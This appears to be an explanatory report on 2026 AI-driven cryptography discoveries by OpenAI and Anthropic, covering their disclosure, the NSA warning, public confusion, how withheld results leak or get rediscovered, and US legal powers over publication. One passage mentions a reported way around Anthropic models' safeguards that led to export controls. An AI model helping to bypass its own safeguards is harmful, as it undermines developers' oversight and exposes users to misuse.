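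On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but ruled out immediate danger. He was the first named official to vouch for the finding. NIST (2026) posted a statement late the same day. As Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains, the agency had reviewed Anthropic's lattice research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It would retire the older methods sooner than planned, but gave no new dates.

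OpenAI and Anthropic first commented publicly on 5 December, in a joint statement. They confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". According to the companies, the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were not an immediate threat to the public, and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies told the government.

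The White House promoted the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called it "critical" that the companies act responsibly. *AI labs confirm key encryption flaws, working with Trump admin to address* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint effort as an attempt to avoid repeating the "chaotic rollout" of the preceding days. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that people did not need to hoard food.

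The statement does not say whether the companies ever went against the government's advice, but it says they had stressed the need to move "responsibly and quickly", which may mean they wanted an earlier announcement. However, VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had anticipated and that all three laboratories were pleased. It is hard to tell from these two accounts which side was delaying the other.

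### Why one finding came out and the other did not

Anthropic's lattice papers give defenders a reason to choose larger keys and prepare a backup, but they give attackers nothing usable, because the new method is slower at real key sizes than methods already in the literature. The timing also favoured publication, because organisations are only now installing the lattice standards and can act on a doubt about them far more easily before installation than after. Publication let other researchers look for improvements and report how serious the problem was.

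The other weaknesses are in systems that people depend on today, and Anthropic's July post had left open what a researcher should do in this case. The companies say the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so the only remedy is to replace the cryptography. This is slow because many applications and devices contain their own copy, and organisations have to find and update each one. If the companies published the method now, attackers could use or develop it in the meantime. Replacement protects only messages sent afterwards, so a company that changes its encryption in 2027 does not protect traffic that someone recorded in 2025.

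Even if the withheld weaknesses pose no immediate threat, publishing them would probably be riskier than publishing the lattice attack, because they are closer to a practical attack. The panel expected people to improve the lattice attack, but even several large improvements would leave it useless. With the withheld findings, by VandeHei's account, the companies thought enough computing power might make an attack practical. In that case, a partial result could save an attacker a good deal of work. Outsiders cannot judge how close the findings are to a practical attack, because the companies and the government have not disclosed that.

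The NSA's codebreakers might also have their own reasons for keeping the weaknesses quiet, but no source offers evidence that this influenced the decision. The agency's public call in December to abandon the older methods is some evidence against it, because the call reached foreign governments too.

### What defenders learned

In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve, including some widely used by websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that operators should isolate and monitor whatever they cannot fix immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for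 National Security Systems* lists further steps, including inventorying every place where a system relies on cryptography and prioritizing the hardware that checks a device's software. Owners may be unable to change that hardware after purchase.

The guidance did not say that anyone had broken or weakened the methods on its removal list, and none of them had approval for national security systems, so readers could not tell which items reflected the new discoveries and which were routine removals. Officials and companies have not said how much weaker the affected systems are, what resources an attack would require, whether it needs a quantum computer, or whether OpenAI and Anthropic found the same thing.

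Suppose a bank has several thousand systems and can replace a few hundred a year. Advice to "move as soon as possible" does not help it choose which to replace first, because the order depends on what the weakness allows. If an attacker can read messages, the bank should start with the systems holding the records that must stay secret longest. If an attacker can forge digital signatures, it should start with the systems that approve payments and install software updates, because a forged update could give the attacker control of a machine however well its data is encrypted.

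The case for withholding the details is that the general advice was sound without them. Geller (2026) spoke to security experts for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still told businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. Quantum computers were already reason enough to do so.

The companies' own migration plans are perhaps the most informative part of the statements, because they show how fast the companies think they should move, given what they found. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would migrate their systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and finish the critical ones earlier. That is about three and a half years ahead of the federal deadline for key exchange in important systems. NIST had still not published a revised timetable.

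### How the messages became mixed

The two findings became public two days apart. On Monday people read that an AI had found an attack on the mathematics of post-quantum encryption. On Wednesday the NSA told them to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. That advice would have seemed absurd to anyone who assumed both stories were about the same discovery.

Many assumed that the NSA's warning concerned Anthropic's papers, or could not rule it out. MeriTalk introduced the warning as following Anthropic's disclosure. Matishak and Martin noticed that the agency had referred to several companies and had left the lattice standards in place, but could not say whether the warning concerned Anthropic's papers. An unnamed US official told The Wall Street Journal that it concerned a different discovery, in an article that appeared in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade,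 Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The companies did not say so on the record until Saturday. The government could have prevented much of the confusion, without revealing anything about the method, by adding a sentence to either of its statements saying that the warning was unrelated to the lattice papers.

Executives' public comments made things worse. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that officials had briefed him on something, that it was a big deal and that readers should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This went well beyond the official statements. Prince soon retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026) found "not very clear" in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Elon Musk issued a warning just after midnight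 on 3 December and said on the 4th that there was "no immediate risk".

The people best placed to correct them mostly stayed silent. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that those who know about the withheld findings have sworn secrecy and could lose access to the most important event in their field if they spoke out. NIST published a statement but did not link to it from its home page or news pages. That left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical information. An independent panel said how worried people should be about the lattice papers, but for the withheld weaknesses the public has had only the word of the companies and government agencies.

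### Whether the research should slow down

On 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, objected to the idea of slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers must be careful in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when others need time to assess them and prepare a remedy, but she opposes slowing the discovery itself. She argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. In her view, no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making them. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

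OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument the next day. They also had a clear interest in that argument if the NSA had asked them to stop.

Officials have not answered her publicly. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials worry that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. If the work were published, China would not need to steal it. Theft is plausible. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, mentions a Financial Times report that both OpenAI and Anthropic remain vulnerable to state hackers.

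Goldwasser can be right that adversaries will make such discoveries, and the officials can still be right to worry about how soon. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which supports her view. But both companies have some of the world's strongest models and a great deal of computing power, and even Google had reportedly made less progress. A stolen method could save a state with weaker models years of work.

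The danger of theft is a good reason to secure the results and limit who works on them, but a weaker reason to stop the research. If the companies had stopped before they found anything, the NSA would have had no discoveries to warn about on 2 December, and defenders would have kept to their old timetable while any adversary continued its own research. The narrower version of the reported request, a small team in close contact with the NSA, meets most of the officials' concern with fewer drawbacks. It also resembles what the companies say they are doing, although they have not said that the NSA supervises the work.

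Goldwasser argues for caution because defenders need time, which suggests that the secrecy should end when they have finished. Neither the companies nor the government has set an end date. If they wait for the last federal systems to switch, the methods could stay secret until 2035.

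## How withheld results become known anyway

People can learn a good deal about a finding without seeing the text that pre-publication review controls. By 5 December 2026, nobody had published the methods behind the encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding, but outsiders were already fairly confident about which ciphers were affected. A few days earlier, others had worked out the title of Anthropic's lattice paper before the company released it.

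### The rumours of November 2026

Anthropic sent out drafts of its lattice papers on 16 November. Eight days later Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" that one or both companies had a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the laboratories were withholding one or more cryptographic "bombshells". He was much less sure what these were, because he had not seen details or heard directly from anyone at a laboratory. He also worried that the story had changed as people passed it on.

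The claim changed further after Aaronson posted it. Infobae describes how his comment about factoring spread on X, and how he then added a note that what he was nearly certain of fell far short of fast factoring. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) recounts that by the weekend X users were predicting "apocalyptic" results, with anyone able to impersonate any website. Aaronson had tried again to clarify on 27 November. *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026) distinguished a theoretical breakthrough that he specifically knew was coming, and that endangered no system in use, from "endless rumors" of dangerous ones about which he knew nothing specific.

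The rumours were partly right. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* quotes an executive at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, who had heard of three breakthroughs, in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE (a lattice problem). Anthropic's paper did attack some versions of Ring-LWE, and the withheld weaknesses probably concern elliptic curves, but nobody has produced evidence of a fast factoring method. The leaks therefore conveyed the subjects fairly well, but not how serious each finding was, which the public most needed to know.

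Some information also came from inside OpenAI. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. The report listed the fields he had warned them about, including factoring, lattices and discrete logarithms (the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on). Publishing that list showed outsiders where to look for the dangerous results the instruction was meant to prevent.

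Once the drafts had gone out, Anthropic could have published early. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) says its author did not understand why the company had not released the paper when the rumours began, since it posed no imminent threat. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the weeks of secrecy "shameful". thezvi replied that critics had wrongly inferred from one harmless finding that nothing else was going on. That does not explain why Anthropic kept holding this paper back after the rumours began. The best argument for waiting is that the outside panel needed time to estimate the attack's cost. Even so, Anthropic could have agreed with the panel on what to publish if the news got out early.

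### The guessed title

On Sunday 29 November Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, wanted to show that he knew about Anthropic's paper without revealing what it was. He posted a hash of its title. (The Block credits the hash to Nadim Kobeissi, but Aaronson and thezvi both name Hoskinson, and Aaronson links to his post.)

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, in this case 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. A person can therefore make what cryptographers call a commitment by publishing the hash now and the text later, when anyone can hash the text to check that it matches.

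An outsider can find the text without reversing the hash by hashing guesses until one matches. Titles in a technical field follow conventions, and rumours had already suggested the likely subjects. If a title has six parts and there are 20 plausible phrases for each, there are 64 million candidates, which a computer testing a million a second can check in about a minute. The security researcher Michael Debono used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's own Fable to generate candidates, and had the answer by 7:10 on Monday morning. The title began "Quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral lattices" and then named a particular class of structured lattices.

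The usual protection is to add a long random string, called a salt, to the text before hashing it, and to reveal the salt later along with the text. Hoskinson's hash had no salt. With one of 128 random bits, Debono would have needed to try up to 2¹²⁸ strings for every candidate title. The unsalted hash gave away more than an ordinary hint because anyone could use it to confirm a correct guess. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the outlet repeated the calculation and got the same match. Anthropic's ledger of hashes avoids this problem only if each entry covers a text too long to guess or includes random data.

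The title was reassuring in one respect, since it concerned quantum algorithms for lattices, not RSA. But it did not indicate the key sizes at which the attack would work, and people drew different conclusions. Aaronson considered the attack impractical but wrote that some of the main post-quantum methods were not really post-quantum. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, predicted that developers would move away from lattice signatures. That evening, about eleven hours after Debono's post, the panel recommended that developers continue adopting lattice signatures.

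### Precautions that point to a cipher

The NSA named no algorithm in its warning of 2 December, but the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred which ones were probably affected in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), published the same day. The agency had told operators who could not yet adopt post-quantum methods to use the strongest options on an older approved list. Valsorda thought that RSA and P-384, a large elliptic curve, might be fine as a stopgap, because the agency would hardly have recommended them if the new discoveries had broken them. The list did not include the smaller, 256-bit curves that browsers and messaging apps use widely, such as P-256 and Curve25519, and he concluded that these were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

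This was clever but not conclusive. The NSA dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, the year of the older list, so the curve's absence in 2026 could have reflected an old policy.

Google gave a much stronger hint within two days. When a browser opens a secure page, it checks a digital certificate, in which an organisation called a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting authorities' keys that use P-256. Visitors to affected sites would see a full-page warning. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) cites an analysis that such keys had signed 173.2 million of the 629.3 million certificates issued in November, or 27.5%. Some of Google's own sites depended on those keys. A company would not normally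 impose that much work on itself and its customers with little more than three months' notice. Google was also one of the companies that had reportedly told the NSA about progress in this field.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also began moving away from P-256, but it said nobody had shared the findings with it, so its move was not a second confirmation of them. Mozilla understood that there had been a substantial advance in classical attacks, which need no quantum computer, on at least one system. If that is correct, it answers an important question that the official statements left open. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that the NSA did not respond when asked whether P-256 was at risk. Kobeissi told the same reporters that the curve probably belonged to a larger family that the discoveries had "partially weakened",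 and that nothing suggested the browser makers thought a practical break existed.

Defenders can hardly avoid revealing what is vulnerable when they fix it. Google cannot get thousands of organisations to replace a cipher without telling them which one, and attackers can study any patch a software vendor issues. During a migration, a company can still withhold the method of attack, but it can no longer conceal the target.

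### When papers stop appearing

American physicists began holding back papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Igor Kurchatov, a physicist in Leningrad, had told the Soviet government in 1939 that fission might have military uses. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, he and his colleagues noticed that the *Physical Review* was printing distinctly fewer papers on the subject. The drop showed that well-informed people on the other side thought the subject worth hiding, though not how to build a bomb. The Soviet physicists took it as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility and tried harder to convince Moscow.

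Aaronson used the same episode, the disappearance of fission research from public view in 1939 and 1940, to warn that post-quantum encryption was urgent. Valsorda (2026) reported in the spring that this vague parallel was the clearest public statement Aaronson felt able to make.

By November people were looking for evidence in what AI companies weren't saying. ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* quotes the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, who told the BBC that nobody was talking about the problem that protects all electronic secrets. He said some people wondered whether the companies had already solved it and were keeping quiet because the consequences would be so great. This inference is much weaker than Kurchatov's. The Soviet physicists had seen a steady supply of papers and then a drop, whereas the AI companies had never regularly published results on factoring. One would also expect silence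 if the companies had found nothing.

Once outsiders know that companies withhold some results, however, they can no longer assume that silence means nothing has happened. A company that has found nothing may struggle to convince anyone. On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, falsely claimed online that there was a proof that ordinary computers could efficiently do everything quantum computers can. That would include breaking RSA, and Chen had to deny the claim publicly.

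### Rediscovery

A withheld result can also become known without a leak, when someone else discovers it independently. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack somebody has found. Hiding the attack leaves the flaw in place, where others can still find it.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people independently find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 secret flaws for which a private group had working attacks, and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such a stock within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phone software and a widely used encryption library, and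 estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

The estimates differ partly because the studies looked at different flaws. The RAND set came from skilled attackers, who have reason to prefer flaws that other people are unlikely to notice. Herr and his colleagues used records of flaws in popular products, which many people were searching at once, often for rewards. The studies also counted rediscoveries differently. Ablon and Bogart could recognise a rediscovery only if someone made the flaw public, while Herr and his colleagues could count duplicate reports to the same vendor. Both methods miss a second discoverer who tells nobody, such as an intelligence agency, so both figures may be too low.

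The difference matters a great deal over longer periods. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept a finding secret for the nine years until 2035, the chance that nobody else discovered it would be 59% at a constant yearly rate of 5.7%, and 13% at a rate of 20%. Flaws in ciphers may be harder to find than flaws in software, because finding them takes unusual mathematical skill. But these rates come from a time when people did nearly all the searching.

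Rediscovery also becomes easier once a rival knows there is something to find. Suppose a search for an attack costs $1 million and succeeds half the time if an attack exists. A rival that sees only a 2% chance that one exists would put its chance of success at 1%, so it would expect to spend $100 million on such searches for each attack it finds. If it learns that someone has already found an attack, the expected cost falls to $2 million, even if it learns nothing about the method. It also has a reason to continue after the first attempts fail, when researchers who doubt that a solution exists tend to give up.

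In March 2026, Google announced a more efficient quantum algorithm for breaking a form of elliptic-curve cryptography. The algorithm needed 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer, while the record as of July was just under 100. Google thought publishing the algorithm would be too risky. Aaronson explains in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that Google instead published a zero-knowledge proof that the algorithm existed.

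A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The friend holds them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which. Google used a far more elaborate version of this idea to show that it had an algorithm of the size it claimed.

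The proof was faulty. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found that it could also "prove" false claims, including that an algorithm could break the encryption without a type of logical operation that it in fact needed. Google corrected the flaw in mid-April, but by then the algorithm was no longer secret. Bischoff writes in the Scientific American article *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that the plan backfired because the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. During those days, other scientists could not use the algorithm, and the flaw meant they could not rely on the proof either. Even a perfect proof would have shown every competitor exactly what was achievable, and the more convincingly a company shows that it has a result, the more it encourages others to look for it.

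AI can shorten the search further, because a company can put a model to work on a problem as soon as it hears that the problem has a solution. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The two proofs establish somewhat different bounds, so OpenAI probably did not just copy Anthropic's. It may have started its search after hearing that the problem had a solution, or it may already have had a proof and published because Anthropic did. In either case, withholding the result would not have kept it from OpenAI for long.

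Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the withheld encryption weaknesses involve an attack on 256-bit curves that the NSA has long known about. Wang thinks the agency gave up the secret only because AI models could now find it. This is speculation, as the main evidence is that the agency stopped recommending P-256 in 2015, which it could also have done because it wanted a larger safety margin for classified information.

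### The price of a vague warning

Bitcoin depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, and its owners had to interpret a warning that did not mention it. CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* reports that the price fell from more than $59,000 on Wednesday 2 December to about $51,000 on Thursday. ETV Bharat's *Why A Cybersecurity Scare Sent Bitcoin And Other Cryptocurrencies Down Sharply?* (2026) reports a price of $48,260 on Friday, about 18% below Wednesday's. Shares in Cloudflare, which sells internet security, rose 12.5% on Thursday.

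The warning was probably an important cause of bitcoin's fall. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) quotes James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares, who thought fears about cryptography had driven Thursday's selling "in significant part". But Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) cites a CoinDesk report that also mentions talk of higher US interest rates and coins moving out of some of the oldest bitcoin wallets. Bitcoin had already fallen from about $97,000 earlier in the year.

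It is even harder to say how much of the loss came from the warning being vague. A clearer statement might have spared bitcoin's owners most of the fall if the discoveries do not affect its curve, or made the fall worse if they do. Kobeissi's reassurance of 30 November was right about the lattice result, but two days later investors learned of other findings.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticised the official communications on the evening of 2 December. He wanted those who withhold a finding to say at least which algorithms it affects and by how much. Defenders could then decide what to replace first, and owners of systems that use other algorithms could stop worrying.

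The case against him is that both facts also help attackers. They can learn where to search from the name of the algorithm, and official confirmation is more useful to them than a blogger's inference. They can judge from the size of the effect whether the search is worth the effort. The best standard attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. If a company announced that it had reduced this to 2¹¹⁰, most attackers would lose interest, because that is still far out of reach. If it announced 2⁸⁰, a wealthy state would have good reason to start looking for the method and to save more recorded traffic. A published figure may also go out of date as soon as someone improves the attack, and organisations that relied on it would then have moved too slowly.

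Buterin's first demand is the easier one to defend. Valsorda had named the 256-bit curves within hours of the NSA's warning, and Google told the whole web to abandon one of them soon after. If Valsorda's inference was right, an official statement would have told attackers little they could not already read on his blog, and it would have spared many defenders from guessing. Disclosing the size of the effect is harder to defend, because nobody outside the small group that knew the findings had worked it out.

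## What governments can compel and what they obtain by asking

OpenAI and Anthropic say they consulted the US government on what to disclose about their encryption findings, and neither has mentioned an order. Probably no agency could have issued one. Congress has never created a general power to stop a dangerous scientific paper, and Admiral Inman tried and failed to get one for cryptography. Agencies have several narrower powers, which depend on where the information came from or what its owner does with it. Most of what officials got from AI companies in 2026 came from asking.

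### Prior restraint

In US law, a prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it occurs. Courts are more hostile to it than to punishment afterwards, because the public never gets to judge what the speaker wanted to say. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that a judge had used to shut a newspaper, though it accepted that a government at war could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost six to three. The justices did not agree on one test, but lawyers often use Justice Potter Stewart's, which is whether disclosure will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

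An attack on a cipher would rarely pass that test, because someone has to turn the paper into a working attack and pay for the computing, and both take time. Officials also weakened their case when they announced that the encryption discoveries of 2026 posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They could reasonably reply that only the secrecy of the methods keeps the threat from being immediate, but no court has considered that argument.

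### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to the military and other agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, which blocks both the patent and publication of the application (Patent Office, Federal Register, 2025). An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who ignores one faces the same penalties that George Davida faced in 1978.

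The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports that 6,471 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2024. The Patent Office had imposed 356 that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a talk by a patent attorney, gives a newer total of 6,543. Most orders apply to inventions that the government helped to develop, and their owners usually expect secrecy (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Orders on private inventors are much rarer, with 25 in fiscal 2023, none in 2024 and, by Hansen's count, 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) considers these orders "constitutionally suspect" because they are prior restraints on private citizens and businesses, and adds that the government has not released the criteria it uses.

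AI companies can easily avoid this power because it applies only to patent applicants. Abstract mathematics is not patentable in the US, and a company that finds an attack on a cipher has little reason to patent it anyway. The NSA sponsored only two of the 674 orders issued from 2020 to 2024. The act matters more for chips and training methods, which companies do patent.

### Export controls and published code

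US export law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad, or to show the information to a foreign national in the country. The State Department licenses military items, and the Commerce Department licenses items with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's list includes systems designed to defeat encryption and the technology for developing them. An AI company could therefore need a licence before sharing an unpublished attack on encryption with a client abroad.

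The Commerce Department's export rules generally exempt published information and research that its authors intend and are free to publish. They also let authors send such manuscripts to foreign reviewers. A company may therefore need a licence to email an attack to one customer in Dubai, but not to post a paper describing it on its website. If the company agrees to withhold the finding, it can no longer use the exemption for research it intends to publish, so cooperating may subject it to tighter export restrictions.

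This freedom was harder to establish for software code. In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one, mainly because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

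The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules so that people could post open-source encryption code after notifying officials. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a binding precedent on licensing, but a different appeals court had held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. Justice Department lawyers had also warned in 1978 that the arms export rules were unconstitutional as applied to cryptographic research. An agency trying to use export law against a paper today would therefore start from a weak legal position.

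It is less clear how far these arguments protect an AI model, particularly one that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the non-profit's lawsuit seeking government records, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

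Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that the letter came after a US company warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The law firm doubts that current law gives Commerce the power to impose these controls. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill before Congress would add the missing power. One of Anthropic's customers also sued. On 26 June Commerce allowed selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely.

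The order stopped the models for 18 days but did not prevent Anthropic from discussing it publicly. The company announced the order the same evening and argued that the weakness was minor and common to other models. The government had not published the letter, its reasons or its legal basis when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared. Commerce has long sent such letters privately to chip exporters. If the recipient also keeps quiet, customers may not learn why a product has disappeared.

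### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to giving the government control over an idea. It defines "restricted data" as all information about designing nuclear weapons, producing the nuclear material that fuels them, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the definition applies no matter who discovered it. A physicist who works out a bomb design from public sources may hold restricted data without having seen a government document. The same is presumably true of a company whose model works out the design.

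The government used this law in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public material and interviews. When the Energy Department learned of his article, it offered to rewrite it without the sensitive parts. The magazine refused, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it would let someone build one at home. He reasoned that wrongly restricting the press for a time would be less serious than the nuclear war that could result if he wrongly allowed publication.

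The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the government can constitutionally own ideas that private people develop on their own.

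Some of Warren's reasoning would apply to an attack on a widely used cipher, since the attack could also save a foreign state years of work. But he relied partly on an act of Congress that specifically covered weapon designs, and no equivalent exists for ciphers. An agency cannot fill that gap by classifying the finding, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

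### Duties accepted by contract

People can sign away part of their freedom to publish. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing to the agency for review, but in 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him hand over all his profits and upheld an order requiring him to submit future manuscripts. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials argued that the review system had become too slow and its standards too vague. A federal appeals court ruled against them, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

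The NSA cannot force a researcher at Anthropic who has never worked for the government to sign a secrecy agreement, but it can require one before telling the researcher anything classified. For example, a classified briefing could tell a cryptographer at an AI company whether a new attack threatens American military codes, but the most restrictive agreements require people to submit related writing for review for the rest of their lives. Without the briefing, the cryptographer is free to publish but has to judge the risk without knowing which codes matter, a problem the NSA's general counsel complained about in 1982. Companies that accept government research money may also have contracts that restrict publication.

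### What an agency could block today

Taken together, these powers leave most AI disclosures outside the government's control.

| Disclosure | Could a US agency block it? |
|---|---|
| A paper on a flaw in a public cipher, privately funded, by authors who have signed nothing | Almost certainly not, unless a court accepted that publication would do immediate and irreparable damage |
| The same finding in a patent application | Yes, with a renewable secrecy order |
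| The same finding, unpublished, sent to a client abroad | Possibly, by refusing an export licence |
| A nuclear weapon design that a model has worked out | Probably, with a court injunction, though no appeals court has ruled on this |
| Writing that a secrecy agreement covers, or classified facts that the government supplied | Yes |
| A benchmark score, a safety report or an account of an accident, without classified or nuclear content | No |
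| A government agency's own evaluation of a model | Yes, because its superiors can simply withhold it |

If nobody involved has signed a secrecy agreement, the first row applies to the withheld encryption weaknesses, and the companies could probably publish them without breaking the law. The last row mattered a great deal in 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed the order that governs the voluntary review of AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30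 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days. It also notes that the public normally gets a model only after the trusted partners do, so the whole delay can exceed 30 days.

The review covers AI models. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for their "development, publication, release, or distribution", where "publication" means making a model available, not printing a paper about it. The order gives no agency a right to read a company's research. It still affects what people learn, because companies usually publish their main report on a model's abilities and risks when they release the model. If they hold the model for a month, the report is usually delayed too. The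 government's own test results are classified, and the order provides for sharing them with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. Through it, the government receives findings before the public does, as a vendor does in coordinated disclosure. The NSA, which has an interest in keeping some flaws secret, helped set it up. Protect Democracy says the White House has not published the terms of participation or named the companies involved.

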